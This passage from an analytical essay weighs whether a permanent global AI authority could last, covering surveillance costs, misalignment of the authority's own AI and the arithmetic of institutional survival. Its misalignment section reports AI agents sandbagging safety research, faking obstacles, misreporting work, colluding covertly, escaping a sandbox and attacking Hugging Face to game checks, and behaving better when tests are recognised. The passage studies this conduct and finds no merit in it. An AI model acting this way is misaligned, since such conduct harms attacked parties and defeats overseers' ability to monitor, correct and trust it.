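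Much of that research needs little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers created about half of those methods with the computing power of fewer than 8 H100s, half the treaty's limit. They used about 10²¹ operations or less, which 8 H100s could perform in a day and a half. Scher calls this amount "effectively undetectable". However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers trying to build the best model would eventually need a larger and more visible test.

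The authority could watch the researchers instead of their computers. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the best AI, though counting every software engineer and AI chip company employee would bring the total to tens of millions. Assigning one investigator, at $200,000 a year, to each of 30,000 researchers would cost $6 billion a year. Doing the same for 30 million people would cost $6 trillion, about 5% of world output. The cost therefore depends far more on whom the authority chooses to watch than on how efficient its investigators are.

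Assigning one investigator to each person monitored would probably be excessive. Scher lists 28 ways to check or encourage compliance, including interviews, sting operations and AI that reviews companies' code for forbidden experiments. Paying informers is cheap. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and has paid them just over $2 billion since 2010. Scher also guesses that making the forbidden research a crime would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people and investors obey the law.

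These methods work on people because people can confess, quarrel with colleagues or want a reward. Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research by the time any treaty takes effect. AI systems are easy to copy, and the smaller ones can run on consumer hardware, so the number of researchers would no longer be small or even countable. But an authority could monitor AI systems much more intrusively without violating anyone's privacy.

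### One AI watcher for each person

*AGI and Lock-in* includes a rough estimate of what it would take to watch everybody. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain. If each of 8 billion people had a watcher running on that hardware all year, the cost would be:

8 billion × 8,766 hours × $10 ≈ $700 trillion a year

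World output in 2026 is about $120 trillion. There were also only enough suitable chips in 2022 to run a few million such watchers.

Hardware has since become cheaper. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s in 2025 at about $500,000, or $31,250 each. About two and a half H100s match the eight A100s, so one watcher's chips would cost about $79,000. If the chips lasted four years and electricity cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, each watcher would cost about $21,000 a year, or $2.40 an hour. This figure leaves out buildings, cooling, staff and profit, which the rental price included, so the saving since 2022 is smaller than it looks. A single H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which might be enough for a watcher if the lower estimates of the brain's computing power are right.

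| Basis of the estimate | Cost per person per hour | Total per year | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight A100s, rented in 2022 | $10 | $700 trillion | 580% |
| The same computing power, bought in 2025 | $2.40 | $170 trillion | 140% |
| One H100, bought in 2025 | $0.96 | $67 trillion | 56% |
| A hundredth of the 2022 price | $0.10 | $7 trillion | 6% |
| A thousandth of the 2022 price | $0.01 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% |

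*AGI and Lock-in* reports that the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. The cost of the computing power needed to monitor the whole world would fall from its 2025 level to 1% of today's world output in about 9 years at the fastest rate and 28 years at the slowest. Advanced AI could shorten these times by speeding up technological progress and making the world richer.

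Electricity would also be a constraint, even if the chips were free. Eight billion H100s would draw 5.6 terawatts, while the world's power stations generate about 3.5 terawatts on average.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a cheaper system in *The vulnerable world hypothesis* (2019). He argued that some future technology might make civilization's devastation almost certain under its default arrangements, and that preventing this would require much stronger policing and global governance. In his most extreme example, everybody wears a "freedom tag" that transmits encrypted audio and video and detects signs of dangerous behaviour. According to the press report *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, equipping everyone would cost less than 1% of world output if each tag cost $140. For 8 billion people, the tags would cost $1.1 trillion, or 1.6 cents per person per hour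 over a year, about 1/600 of the 2022 figure for a watcher.

A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that Bostrom made a conditional claim, that mass surveillance would be necessary if a biotechnology existed that let one malicious person cause a pandemic killing billions.

These estimates differ mostly because they use different definitions of "watching". An AI doesn't need to pay full attention to someone who is asleep. If it read transcripts of everything people say and write, averaging 20,000 words per person per day, at $1 per million words, the reading would cost about $58 billion a year, or 0.05% of world output. The recording devices would then be the main expense. Transcripts would miss someone working silently in a laboratory, but the authority could more closely watch people with the skills or materials to do serious harm.

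### How much the authority needs to see

The cost might be much smaller if, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest, a dominant institution had to control only weapons, rival industries and departure into space. Rockets, chip factories and the power lines that feed large data centres are easy to spot. Controlling these three things would cost about as much as inspecting large data centres, perhaps a few billion dollars a year.

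Weapons are the difficult case, because a small team might be able to make a dangerous virus in an ordinary laboratory. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that any civilization that wanted to survive would have to prevent worldwide destruction, so this cost does not count specifically against permanent institutions. That is a fair point about how permanent institutions compare with others, but the authority would still have to pay the cost. An authority that cared only about its own survival could pay less, because it would have to stop only attacks that could destroy all its scattered copies at once.

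The case for limited surveillance is therefore convincing for rival industries and spaceflight, but much less so for biological weapons. An authority that promised to protect people from those would have a reason to monitor everyone.

### False alarms and silent devices

Cheap surveillance of everyone would produce a huge number of false alarms, because very few people are planning a catastrophe. The share of flagged people who are guilty is

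*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the proportion of people who are guilty, *s* is the chance that the system flags a guilty person and *f* is the chance that it flags an innocent one.

Suppose 10,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting something terrible, and the system checks everyone daily. Over a year it flags 99% of the plotters, and on any given day it wrongly flags one innocent person in a million. Even a detector this accurate would produce 8,000 false alarms a day, or 2.9 million a year, and only 9,900 correct ones a year. About one flagged person in 300 would be guilty. If each case took two working days, the authority would need about 27,000 investigators. If the system wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day instead, it would need 2.7 million.

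A second AI could review the alarms before any human investigated. If it cleared 99% of the innocent people and 5% of the guilty ones, about a quarter of those remaining would be guilty. But the second AI might make the same mistakes as the first. For example, both might suspect a scientist who was growing a virus to develop a vaccine.

The two systems together would also miss almost 600 of the 10,000 plotters. Missing them would matter little if the aim were to prevent a rival industry, which needs thousands of people to cooperate for years, but a single undetected team could release a virus. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more plotters but produce more false alarms. False alarms are a smaller problem for data centre inspectors. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting aluminium smelters, which use as much power as large data centres, and a visit that finds only a smelter wastes a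 day of the inspector's time.

Encryption would hide messages from a system that reads internet traffic, but not from a microphone or camera next to the person writing them. The authority would therefore need a device near everyone and have to respond whenever one stopped working. If each device failed about once every three years, more than 7 million would fail every day. Most would have flat batteries or broken parts, so a plotter could break his own device without standing out.

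Until the dominant stage, the authority would have to rely on governments to send police to check, and they would do so only if they wanted to. A hostile government would protect its own secret projects, but it might willingly watch its citizens and share some of the results in return for the technology. Refusal by states therefore limits what the authority can learn about governments more than what it can learn about ordinary people.

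### When cost stops being the limit

Cost is already a minor obstacle to monitoring large data centres. In the human-run stage the limit is political, because governments have to let inspectors in and pay for them. More money would buy more investigators to monitor small computers and research, but no known method finds every small group of chips, and detection gets harder each year unless the authority stops algorithms from improving.

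In the automated stage, watching people through transcripts and cheap recording devices, at least, could become affordable, and computing power would no longer be the main obstacle to it. The authority would still depend on states for access to their territory and for police to act on alarms. Giving everyone a watcher as capable as a human would require far more chips and electricity than the world produces, and the states that controlled the chip factories could refuse to supply the chips.

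In the dominant stage the authority would control those factories, and its economy could probably afford a watcher for each person. The remaining limit would be how quickly it could build chips and power stations, which might delay complete surveillance for years or decades, but the authority could watch the most dangerous people first. High costs therefore make it doubtful that an authority could watch everyone soon after its founding, but they give little reason to expect that it never could.

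## Misalignment of the authority's own AI: experiments and incidents

The estimates of the cost of worldwide surveillance assume that the AI systems doing the watching report honestly to the people who run the authority. Most arguments that an authority could be permanent make a similar assumption, because they rely on aligned AI to replace unreliable soldiers, officials and judges. Skeptics point out that nobody has shown how to make superhuman AI reliably serve its operators. If nobody ever does, human rulers could not use it to stay in power permanently.

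*AGI and Lock-in* uses a standard of reliability that allows for mistakes. An aligned system has to pursue its goal at least as well as an exceptionally competent and motivated person would. Its failures have to be accidental, and it must never choose an action because that action would undermine the institution. An AI judge could still count as aligned if it misread a treaty, but not if it hid evidence from its supervisors. So the skeptic needs evidence that AI systems knowingly act against their instructions, not just that they make errors.

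### How AI systems could fail the authority

Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding results rather than by writing their goals directly. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, including behaviour nobody wanted. In an early example, an AI that played a boat-racing game learned to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race, because hitting them earned points. Researchers call this reward hacking. If an authority rewarded its AI inspectors for closing cases, some might learn to close them without investigating.

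A system might also behave well only when its situation looks like a test. The authority would approve it based on its test results and discover its other behaviour later, perhaps after giving it control of the police. This could happen without the system planning to deceive anyone, if it had learned to be careful only in situations with certain features that tests have and real work lacks.

AI systems could also work together to disobey their instructions. An institution that uses copies of an AI to check each other gains little if the copies help each other break the rules. Cooperating copies can divide up the work and persuade reluctant copies to join in, whereas copies that only share a blind spot make the same mistake separately.

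### Tests that a system can recognize

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason, before it acted, about a set of written rules that forbade covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction. On 26 tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common, so the true improvement may be smaller than measured.

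An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a system breaks its rules 5% of the time when a situation looks real and 0.1% of the time when it looks like a test, and that it recognizes nine tests out of ten. Testers will measure a failure rate of 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%. In real use the rate will be 5%, more than eight times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would make the measurement more precise but would not fix this error, which requires more realistic tests.

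Developers can also look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that this method was becoming less effective, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI later described a case that its monitors had missed. Its researchers noticed that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, did poor work on some safety research. It added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. The researchers then gave it matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as work on AI capabilities. It met about 10% of the hidden criteria on the safety tasks and about 16% on the capabilities tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that telling the model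 to be careful widened the gap by half. In most of the original sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform.

OpenAI found no evidence that the model did this strategically. One of its researchers suggested that the model treated the tasks as questionable but avoided refusing openly. Inc. Russia reports that the company's safety training may have accidentally rewarded silently avoiding controversial subjects, and that one of its grading tools scored silent refusals higher than open ones. This looks more like a bad habit learned in training than a deliberate plan. But a permanent authority would probably use AI for much of its research on keeping later AI aligned, and a habit like this could make each new generation less reliable without anyone noticing.

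### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest evidence of AI agents cooperating against their instructions comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but agents found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's account. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, also sent three investigators, one from Redwood Research, to OpenAI for six days.

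METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and were inclined to help their peers. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own results but would give the others useful information.

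OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly tried to cheat in complex ways, and the training reinforced the cheating. Unauthorized communication also became more common. OpenAI thinks this communication began because it had trained agents to work together on some tasks, and they did the same on tasks they were supposed to do alone.

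The choice of tasks made the problem worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR reports that ExploitGym's developers estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to attack in the intended way. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

Much of this effort was pointless. Most agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, but they believed that OpenAI would also check how they had found it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

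The incident is weaker evidence about an AI takeover than it might seem, since the agents were trying to get a passing score and showed little sign of seeking power for its own sake. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of METR's report, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The main model was an experimental one that OpenAI did not intend to release, and it lacked some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that the customer version's instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during these tasks more than a hundredfold.

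According to METR, over 90% of 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. But METR counted only agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack began. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the figure does not show what an average agent would have done.

Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was clearly unethical. Another stopped because it had doubts, then continued after a fellow agent posted a go-ahead, which it treated as authorization. If an authority's AI systems gave each other instructions, they would need to distinguish legitimate orders from messages sent by systems with no right to give orders.

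OpenAI was slow to recognise what its agents were doing. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not understand how significant this was. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it had not turned on such monitoring for these tests.

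METR's investigators also had to rely on AI, because they had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. They gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that had run about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators caught several errors in its work and no lies, but they could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 transcripts also contained false entries that agents had planted, apparently as small tests. A global authority would have to delegate far more of its auditing to AI systems, and it could trust those systems only if other audits were reliable.

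### Progress in ability without progress in alignment

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the task its user had authorized without asking first.

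The model had also become better at difficult work. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it had become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. An authority would face the same difficulty, since it would want AI inspectors that persisted with uncooperative companies without ever exceeding their legal powers.

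Neither report gives failure rates, so the size of the change is unclear. The episode shows that a newer model is not always better aligned. It also shows that a developer's tests can catch a problem and lead the company to cancel a release, though only when the model fails them. OpenAI intends to use the same base model for future versions and to reward the right behaviour in training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. This may work, but it relies on the kind of training that taught earlier models to cheat.

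The problem seems to extend beyond one company. METR mentions other incidents in which agents from different developers set up unauthorized message boards. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over what he described as at least 80 cyber incidents. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

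### Evidence that developers can fix these failures

Developers have corrected many misaligned behaviours after finding them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and trained the model further. Better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. The problems arose partly because models were worse at remembering their instructions during long tasks, and training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it.

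This is progress, as is the thirtyfold fall in covert actions in the Apollo Research study. An authority meant to last for centuries would still have to worry about the remaining failures. If 1,000 AI systems each faced one temptation, with an independent 0.4% chance of a covert action, the chance of at least one covert action would be about 98%. One misbehaving system might do little harm if the others reported it, but in July many of the other agents joined in, and a vote among them would have approved the attack.

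The 0.4% rate comes from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work could be much lower. It could also be higher if the model recognized many of the tests.

OpenAI made these repairs after someone noticed a failure. It acknowledges that test conditions "will never perfectly match" actual use, so it recommends limited deployment and the ability to pause or roll back. An authority could follow this advice while people still did the important work, but if it gave an AI control of an army and the AI refused to return control, the authority could not simply roll back the decision.

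Outside inspection might also help. OpenAI has announced a pilot programme that lets Apollo Research, METR and two other organizations examine experimental models, training data and monitoring systems, according to Inc. Russia. Apollo Research will look for signs of sabotage, but only in models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material. A global authority might accept similar inspections at first, but it could exclude inspectors at any time once it reached the dominant stage.

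Pachocki himself wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. His statement concerns companies racing to build more capable systems, so it leaves open whether an authority that could go slowly would solve these problems.

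### Whether an authority would have an easier problem

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge many arguments that alignment could be very difficult. But they think that people who wanted a permanent institution would only need to solve a simpler version of the problem, which is probably solvable with enough time and investment.

The authority could manage with AI of roughly human ability, so it would not need to align anything much smarter. A skeptic has some reason to doubt that this would make the authority safe, because of the Hugging Face incident. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. An authority with millions of human-level AI systems would therefore have to control what they could do as a group, which might be well beyond human ability.

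An authority that keeps its own AI at human level also needs everyone else to stop there. In September 2026 Pachocki wrote in an essay for OpenAI that he strongly expected progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. If he is right and no authority prevents it, companies or states might move past human level soon after reaching it. The authority would then be outmatched by the systems it was supposed to regulate.

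Finnveden and colleagues reply that a dominant institution could ban unaligned rivals, so its AI would not have to compete with them. This is probably true once the institution is dominant, but an authority would want highly capable AI in order to become dominant, and it would have to align that AI while it still had rivals. It might avoid this problem by first enforcing a ban with human inspectors and its member states' police, then studying alignment for as long as necessary. MIRI's draft treaty is an attempt to gain time in this way. But the ban would last only while the states cooperated, and a member that suspected another of cheating might press the authority to deploy its AI early.

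The third simplification is that an institution without competitors could use slow and expensive methods, such as studying an AI system's internal workings in great detail before using it. Competition discourages caution but does not prevent it entirely. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had interrupted some training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, even though its rivals were still working.

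Money was not the main obstacle in July, however. OpenAI already had a monitoring system that might have caught the agents, and some of its staff had seen early warning signs. The failure was partly organizational, and a richer institution could make the same mistake. Hugging Face also disclosed the attack before OpenAI had connected it with its own agents. If an authority controlled everything, no independent victim could raise the alarm. Extra money also wouldn't help much if the authority spent it on tests that its AI could recognize.

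Finnveden and colleagues also point out that the AI's values would only need to be similar enough to the founders'. A system enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction could decide some borderline cases differently, provided it stopped flagrant violations and rarely interfered with normal life. The founders might reasonably prefer one imperfect transfer to an AI over many imperfect transfers between human generations. This argument covers honest differences of judgement, but not a system that prioritizes its score over the purpose of its task. Such a system might enforce the ban correctly for years and then find an easier way to look successful.

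A brain emulation would avoid some of these difficulties because it would start with the goals of the person it copied. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect newly designed AGI to arrive first.

They add that human regimes are often quite stable even though many of their officials have other aims, so an institution whose AI was basically aligned from the start should find staying stable much easier. But an AI could share everything it learns with a thousand copies in an hour, which human officials cannot do with their colleagues. Regimes also benefit from officials' fear of punishment, which may not restrain a system that has many copies and does not care about surviving.

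The argument that an authority would have an easier alignment problem is therefore strongest if the authority is already dominant and willing to wait. An authority that still has rivals and impatient members would face a problem much like the one companies face today. Finnveden and colleagues concede that there may be no time to solve alignment if developers deploy AGI widely first. A ban imposed before dangerous AI exists would give an authority time that a later ban could not.

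### The dilemma for the skeptic

If alignment succeeds, several other reasons to doubt that the authority could become irreversible weaken. Aligned AI could replace staff who form factions, repair decaying rules and software, and keep working for an unpopular government. But aligned AI would not by itself give the authority chip factories or armies, and other countries could have it too. A skeptic who expects alignment to succeed should therefore rely mainly on the arguments that states will refuse to hand over power and that capable AI will spread to rivals.

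If alignment fails, the human rulers could lose control of the authority. This would defeat a plan to keep particular people in charge forever or to enforce a charter they had written. It might make little difference to everyone else, because the AI systems would control the same surveillance network and weapons, and could protect their own goals with the methods the founders had planned to use.

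*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and of any realistic way to regain it. People might survive and even prosper under such disempowerment. The paper analyses how such outcomes could occur but does not estimate their probability.

An authority might lose control to its AI gradually, without a rebellion. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes institutions that hand decisions to AI because people are slower, until people lose the expertise to overrule it. Elections continue, but elected officials merely approve what AI recommends. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls to a point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These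 numbers come from a theoretical model and are not a forecast. The mechanism is plausible for an authority whose board meets for a few days a year and relies on AI summaries, and the board might never know when it had lost control.

Alignment could also fail in ways that leave more room for recovery.

| How the authority's AI turns out | Who would hold power | Could people change course? |
|---|---|---|
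| It reliably serves its operators | The authority's rulers, or whoever wrote its charter | Only if states or rivals still had enough leverage |
| It fails visibly while states still hold the armies | States | Yes |
| It fails after taking over the armies, and its systems cooperate | The AI systems | Probably not |
| It fails after taking over the armies, and its systems work against each other | Nobody, at least for a while | Perhaps, after a great deal of damage |

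The agents in July divided up work and followed one another's leads, but they also interfered with each other's projects. An authority run by systems like these might break down instead of becoming a stable AI government. That would end its power, but it could be catastrophic if the systems controlled armies.

Early, visible misalignment best supports the skeptical argument, because it would give governments a reason to keep AI away from police and military power. The Hugging Face incident has already led to pauses in training, a lawsuit and outside inspections. One of METR's investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and said it might be the last. Later systems may misbehave less obviously, as GPT-6 Astra did on safety research. Governments could then mistake a lack of incidents for successful alignment and give an unaligned system control of their armies.

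## How the reasons combine over time: arithmetic, base rates and forecasts

An authority that kept its member states and control of its own AI for its first ten years would have to do the same in the next ten, and in every decade after that. Skeptics can therefore argue that even if each threat is unlikely in any particular year, an authority that faces all of them for long enough should eventually meet one it cannot survive. This is correct if the yearly risk stays constant, but it can be wrong if the risk keeps falling.

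### What a small yearly risk does

An institution's hazard rate is the chance that it ends in a given period, if it has lasted until then. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of lasting 100 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 4 in 100,000. Lowering the rate to 0.1% only makes these periods about ten times longer. At any constant rate above zero, the chance of lasting forever is zero.

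If the rate changes, and *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the rates in each year, the chance of lasting *n* years is

(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ)

The probability that the authority survives *n* periods shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, unless the sum of its risks of ending in each period, *h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ + …, is finite. The authority can therefore be permanent only if that risk falls quickly enough.

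| Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% every year | 90% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100, then 1 in 101, then 1 in 102, and so on | 50% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 1% at first, then 1% smaller each year than the year before | 53% | 37% | 37% |

In the third row the risk falls every year, but so slowly that the authority is still certain to end. In the last row the yearly risks add up to a finite total, so the authority has a 37% chance of lasting forever.

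The same arithmetic applies to a change of policy or a successful challenge from outside, but with different rates. If an authority had a 0.01% yearly chance of closing and a 5% yearly chance of abandoning one of its main policies, it would have a 99% chance of surviving a century and a 99% chance of abandoning that policy within that time.

Nobody knows what the rates would be, and averaging the possible rates gives the wrong answer. Suppose an observer thinks the yearly risk of the authority ending is equally likely to be 1% or, because AI has removed most dangers, one in a million. At the average rate of about 0.5%, the authority would have a 0.7% chance of lasting 1,000 years. But it would almost certainly last that long if the lower rate were correct, so the observer should put the chance at about 50%. A skeptic who is 90% sure of the higher rate should still put it at about 10%.

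A longer time span can also weaken the skeptic's case. A post about world government on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy argues that totalitarians are very unlikely to take power at any one time, but that the risk builds up over centuries. It adds that no totalitarian movement has ever taken power in an advanced, long-established democracy, but most people under a world government founded in the next century or so would never have lived in such a democracy.

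If the wrong people had a 0.1% chance each year of capturing a well-run authority, they would have a 39% chance of doing it within 500 years. The share of time they would control it in the long run also depends on how easily others could reverse the capture. With a 1% yearly chance of reversal, they would control it about 9% of the time (0.1 / (0.1 + 1)). With a 0.01% chance, they would control it about 91% of the time.

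### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill argues that the risk of losing power need not stay constant, because rulers can keep lowering it. In his Forethought essay, he imagines the leaders of a one-world government who will very probably hold power for 10 years. They use that time to make another 20 years in power very likely, then use the 20 years to secure 40, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. He thinks rulers could probably reach it already, before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

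After *n* stages the rulers have lasted 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years, so 17 stages take them past a million years. "Very probably" still leaves some risk in each stage, and the outcome depends heavily on how large that risk is.

| Time to reach | Stages needed | Chance with a 10% risk per stage | Chance with a 1% risk per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 7 | 48% | 93% |
| 1 million years | 17 | 17% | 84% |
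| 1 billion years | 27 | 6% | 76% |
| 1 trillion years | 37 | 2% | 69% |

If the risk of failure stays at 10% or 1% per stage, the rulers eventually fail, because each stage multiplies their chance of survival by 0.9 or 0.99. Even with each stage twice as long as the last, permanence requires the risk per stage to fall. If it halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the rulers would have about an 81% chance of never failing. But permanence in this strict sense matters little to anyone living under the authority, since a constant 1% risk per stage rules it out and still leaves the authority more likely than not to last a trillion years.

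Keeping the risk per stage constant is hard because each stage is twice as long as the last, so the rulers have to halve the yearly risk every time. Suppose a danger they cannot reduce, such as a flaw shared by every copy of their AI, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying them each year. It adds only 0.01 percentage points to the risk of the first stage, but it would have a 99.9% chance of destroying them during the seventeenth, which lasts about 655,000 years.

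*AGI and Lock-in* gives a reason to expect the risk to fall anyway. Much of the work needed for stability may only have to be done once, such as building a system to enforce international agreements or to vet essential AI continuously. After that, making a society's institutions last several orders of magnitude longer might take little extra effort. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that other factors could make each further increase harder.

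The skeptic's case is strongest in the early stages. The first three last 70 years in total, and the authority might depend on its member states throughout. If each of these three stages carried a 30% risk and the other fourteen carried 1% each, the authority would have a 34% chance of surviving the first 70 years and a 30% chance of reaching a million years. Nearly all the risk would fall within those 70 years, a shorter period than the UN has already existed.

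MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may have started a process like this. Their constitution has kept liberal values alive, in modified form, for over 250 years by his count, and AI might enforce those values if the country wins the race to superhuman AI. But he chose a constitution that lasted, while France adopted four between 1791 and 1799.

### How long states and empires have lasted

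History offers some evidence on whether institutions become safer as they age. *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) found that empires did not become less likely to fall as they got older. It covered 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, which lasted about 220 years on average. Their lifespans followed an exponential distribution, which is what a constant hazard rate produces. An empire that had lasted 500 years was as likely to fall in the next year as one that had lasted 50.

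This is surprising, because anything that has lasted a long time has presumably developed traits that help it survive. *Contact Inequality* (2020) raises this objection for species. In *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, Ciliberti (2025) replies that an empire competes with neighbours that are also adapting, so it has to keep improving just to stay as safe as it was. He tested Arbesman's result on 168 empires and again found an exponential distribution. The average lifespan was 298 years, which implies a risk of ending of about 0.34% per year, and half of the empires lasted at least 210 years.

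Ciliberti found no significant departure from the exponential pattern, but his test was lenient because he had estimated the average from the same data. The fit is also weakest for the longest-lived empires, which matter most to an argument about permanence. If an empire's chance of ending were a constant 0.34% a year, about one in 800 would last 2,000 years. Two of the 168 empires in the database, Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in southern India, lasted around that long. This may only reflect how the compilers defined an empire, since they counted the Roman and Byzantine empires as one but each Chinese dynasty separately.

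Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *The vulnerability of aging states*, using data on 324 premodern states. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries after its founding and then stabilized, which allowed a few states to last for millennia. It stabilized at a high level, though, according to the researchers' account quoted in Resilience. The increase may understate how much individual states weakened, because fragile states tend to end early and the sturdier ones that remain lower the measured risk as the group ages.

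The two studies disagree about young states, but neither found the continuing fall in risk that permanence requires.

An authority without rivals might last longer than these states, because Ciliberti's explanation for the constant risk relies on competition. He also thinks that a large empire's collapse is more likely to result from a rare external shock, such as a massive invasion or a major climate crisis, than from gradual decline. No outside power could invade a worldwide authority. AI might also make a large territory easier to govern. *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026), which models the territory of fourteen empires, interprets the limits on their size as the result of growing administrative, fiscal, logistical and coordination burdens. A curve fitted to territory cannot show which burden mattered most, but AI could plausibly reduce all of them.

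The explanations that Scheffer and colleagues suggest would still apply to an authority without rivals. They include environmental damage, growing inequality, increasing complexity and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense. The researchers did not establish which of these causes, if any, was responsible. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, said that droughts and other catastrophes are often "just triggers" and that their effect depends on a society's internal dynamics, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). If he is right, a world with one authority would have fewer triggers, but the authority could become just as fragile.

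The speed of events could also change the rates. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that AI can think much faster than people, so wars and shifts of power might happen much faster too. If history ran ten times as fast, Ciliberti's rate of 0.34% a year would become about 3.4%, and an empire's chance of lasting a century would fall from 71% to about 3%. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman instead conclude that rulers who wanted to stay safe just for their own lifetimes would have to make their institutions far more stable than past ones, and could then extend that stability with little extra effort.

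About four in ten international organizations had ended by 2015. They resemble an AI authority more closely in legal form, but none of them had armies or advanced AI. No worldwide authority of the kind people fear has ever existed, so any estimate of its chance of ending in a given year is a guess, whichever group we compare it with.

### Why the reasons cannot simply be multiplied

A skeptic might list the seven obstacles to permanence that the previous sections describe: factions and decay, dependence on states, loss of public support, the spread of AI, the cost of monitoring, value drift and misalignment. If the authority had a 50% chance of overcoming each one, and these chances were independent, it would have a 0.8% chance of overcoming all seven.

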